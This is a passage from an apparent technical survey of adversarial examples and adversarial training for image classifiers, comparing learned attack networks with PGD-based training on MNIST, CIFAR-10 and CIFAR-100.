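$$\min_{\theta} \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big).$$

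The changes give the recogniser $f_\theta$ a shortcut to the right label, so the recogniser learns the shortcut instead of the face and fails on clean photographs. *Unlearnable Faces* points out that this method assumes the snooper trains on the pictures exactly as published, and the paper drops that assumption.

### Baluja and Fischer's proposal for stronger classifiers

In the privacy game the classifier is the threat, but the same mathematics applies when it is the system under attack. Adversarial training, the most direct defence, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Kurakin and colleagues had found that it costs a little accuracy on ordinary images and gives robustness only against the kind of attack in the training data. Baluja and Fischer thought that their networks' more varied output might overcome this limit. Their proposal runs as follows:

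1. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the classifier as it stands partway through training.
2. Pick several target classes at random and train one attack network for each against the checkpoint.
3. Continue training the classifier, replacing a fraction of each batch with altered images from these networks.
4. Use an altered image only if the current classifier gives it the target label and its reconstruction loss is below a threshold.
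5. When a network stops fooling the classifier, replace it with a new one trained for another random class.

The threshold in the fourth step discards the badly distorted images that a soft penalty lets through. The procedure is practical because an attack network trains far faster than the classifier. Baluja and Fischer left testing it to future work.

An attack network's failure, used in the fifth step as a sign of progress, may not mean that the classifier has become more robust. The classifier could have learned to recognise the blur or checkerboard pattern that the network leaves on its images, and to handle those images separately. A replacement network with the same architecture would leave similar traces, so it might fail too, even if the classifier were just as vulnerable as before to attacks that don't leave them.

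Replacing old attack networks with new ones also risks making the classifier forget earlier attacks. Hamm and Mehra ran a comparable cycle on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method instead of trained networks. In each round they attacked the current classifier, then retrained it on a mixture of clean images and the new adversarial ones. With pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the classifier after 80 rounds got 95.7% of freshly attacked digits right, but only 64.8% of the attacked digits from the first round. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 96.9% and 31.2%. To avoid this, Baluja and Fischer's procedure would probably need to keep training on some images from retired networks.

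### Training a classifier and an attacker together

The nearest tests of the proposal train one attacker and one classifier side by side, updating both throughout. If $f(u, v)$ is the average loss of a classifier with weights $u$ on images altered by an attacker with weights $v$, the aim is

$$\min_u \max_v f(u, v).$$

Simply alternating between the players can fail. Jiang, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player changes $x$ to lower the product and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $s$ at once, $x$ becomes $x - sy$ and $y$ becomes $y + sx$. Each such step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + s^2$, so the players circle the solution without reaching it.

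Hamm and Mehra add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

$$f(u, v) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial v} \right\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is large when a small change in the attacker's weights would greatly harm the classifier, so it trains the classifier against the attacker's next step as well as its current one. In the toy problem the penalty is $\gamma x^2/2$, which pulls $x$ towards zero at every step. For small steps, this turns the circling into a spiral that reaches the solution.

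Their attacker outputs a whole altered image, as an adversarial autoencoder does, but with a hard $L_\infty$ limit on the perturbation. It has three fully connected layers of 300 units and receives the true label along with the image. The attack is untargeted, so any misclassification counts as success.

On MNIST, joint training with a budget of 0.2, on the scale from −1 to 1, produced a classifier that was 99.0% accurate against a learned attacker and 89.1% accurate against the fast gradient sign method, which was not used in training. An undefended classifier scored 0.1% and 6.7%, respectively. With a budget of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy against the learned attacker from 10.3% under plain alternation to 63.6%.

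The results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05, are much less encouraging:

| Classifier | Accuracy against the learned attacker | Accuracy against the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.6% | 23.4% |
| Trained with the learned attacker | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Trained with the fast gradient sign method | 65.7% | 51.9% |

The undefended classifier is 77.8% accurate on clean images, so joint training almost cancels the effect of the learned attack. Against a single gradient step, which is about the weakest per-input attack in use, joint training adds only 3.5 points of accuracy. Hamm and Mehra don't report clean accuracy for the classifiers trained with learned attackers, and they didn't test those classifiers against a multi-step attack.

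### Why the robustness doesn't carry over

For any classifier $f_u$ and perturbation budget $\epsilon$, an attacker network $g_v$ that outputs a permitted change satisfies

$$\max_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(f_u(x_i + g_v(x_i)), y_i\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_u(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big).$$

The left side uses one set of weights for all $N$ images, while the right side uses the best change for each image. The same holds for an attacker that outputs whole images, since every permitted image is the original plus some permitted change. Training against a learned attacker lowers the left side, but the right side can stay high. In practice, training doesn't fully control even the left side, because gradient ascent doesn't find the best attacker weights.

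Testing with a weak per-input attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. When Hamm and Mehra trained an MNIST classifier against the fast gradient sign method with their penalty, it kept 91.5% accuracy against that method at a budget of 0.2, but only 4.4% against a learned attacker. Gradient masking is a likely reason. It leaves an attacker without useful gradients at the original image, so a single step misses damaging changes that exist nearby. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, several defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 were shown soon afterwards to rely on gradient masking. A defence therefore needs testing with strong attacks that compute many steps for each image.

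### Evaluation with strong per-input attacks

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide such a test in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*. Their attacker is a convolutional network that outputs only a perturbation. A final tanh, multiplied by the budget, keeps each pixel's change within about 8 brightness steps out of 255. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against three versions of the attacker. The first receives only the image. The second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss for that image, and the third applies the second twice, with a fresh gradient each time.

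They then attacked the finished classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD) and with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. The first row gives published figures for a classifier that Madry and colleagues trained against PGD.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given | not given |
| Learned attacker, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | not given | not given |
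| Learned attacker, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% |
| Learned attacker, two gradient steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |

The image-only attacker is the closest of the three to Baluja and Fischer's networks, and training against it gave no robustness. Accuracy under attack was 0.01%, or one test image in 10,000. This failure would not have shown up in weaker tests. When trained against a smaller version of the same attacker, the classifier kept 28.4% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method. Against 10-step attacks transferred from an undefended surrogate, it kept 26.0%, compared with 5.6% for an undefended classifier.

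Jiang and colleagues attribute the image-only attacker's problems to the missing gradient. Without it, all the attacker's information about the classifier is in its weights, and this information goes out of date each time the classifier changes. A gradient supplies current information for every image. They also found that training with the image-only attacker was unstable. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) makes the related argument that a convolutional generator has too many parameters for stable two-player training, and uses a recurrent network instead.

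Jiang and colleagues go further and say that the methods of Baluja and Fischer and of Xiao and colleagues resist only simple attacks on simple datasets. Baluja and Fischer only proposed their method, so there was no trained classifier to judge. Their proposal also differs from the image-only experiment in ways that could matter. It uses several networks with different targets, trains each one fully against a fixed checkpoint, and discards images that fail to fool the classifier. Each new network would therefore start out well adapted to the classifier, whereas the image-only attacker may never have been. The inequality still applies to the proposal, though, and it would have to improve greatly on 0.01%.

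The attackers that work need a gradient from the classifier for every image. They therefore lose the main convenience of a trained network and are closer to a per-input attack with a learned update rule. Training with them is still faster than PGD training. An epoch took 618 seconds with one gradient and 805 with two, compared with 1,311 for PGD.

The comparison with PGD training is more reliable on CIFAR-100, because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves instead of using published figures. Against a 100-step PGD attack, the classifier trained with two gradient steps had 29.75% accuracy and the baseline had 22.06%. Their accuracies on clean images were 60.95% and 62.68%, respectively.

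A smaller attacker that shrank the image inside the network made training unstable, which the researchers attribute to lost information. Passing the input directly to the last layer stabilised training. A classifier trained with the smaller attacker and one gradient kept 53.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of PGD but 42.7% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The classifier trained with the full-sized attacker was more accurate against Carlini and Wagner's attack than against PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have made the smaller attacker look like the better choice for training.
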